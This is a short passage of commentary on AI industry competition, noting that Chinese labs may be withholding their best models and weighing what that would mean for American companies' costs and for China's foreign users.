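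The United States may not always have this option. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves. If they stopped publishing strong models altogether, American companies would have to find cheap ones elsewhere, and JPMorganChase's argument about cost would be stronger. But China would also lose many foreign users, because its models reach them only through other companies' chips.
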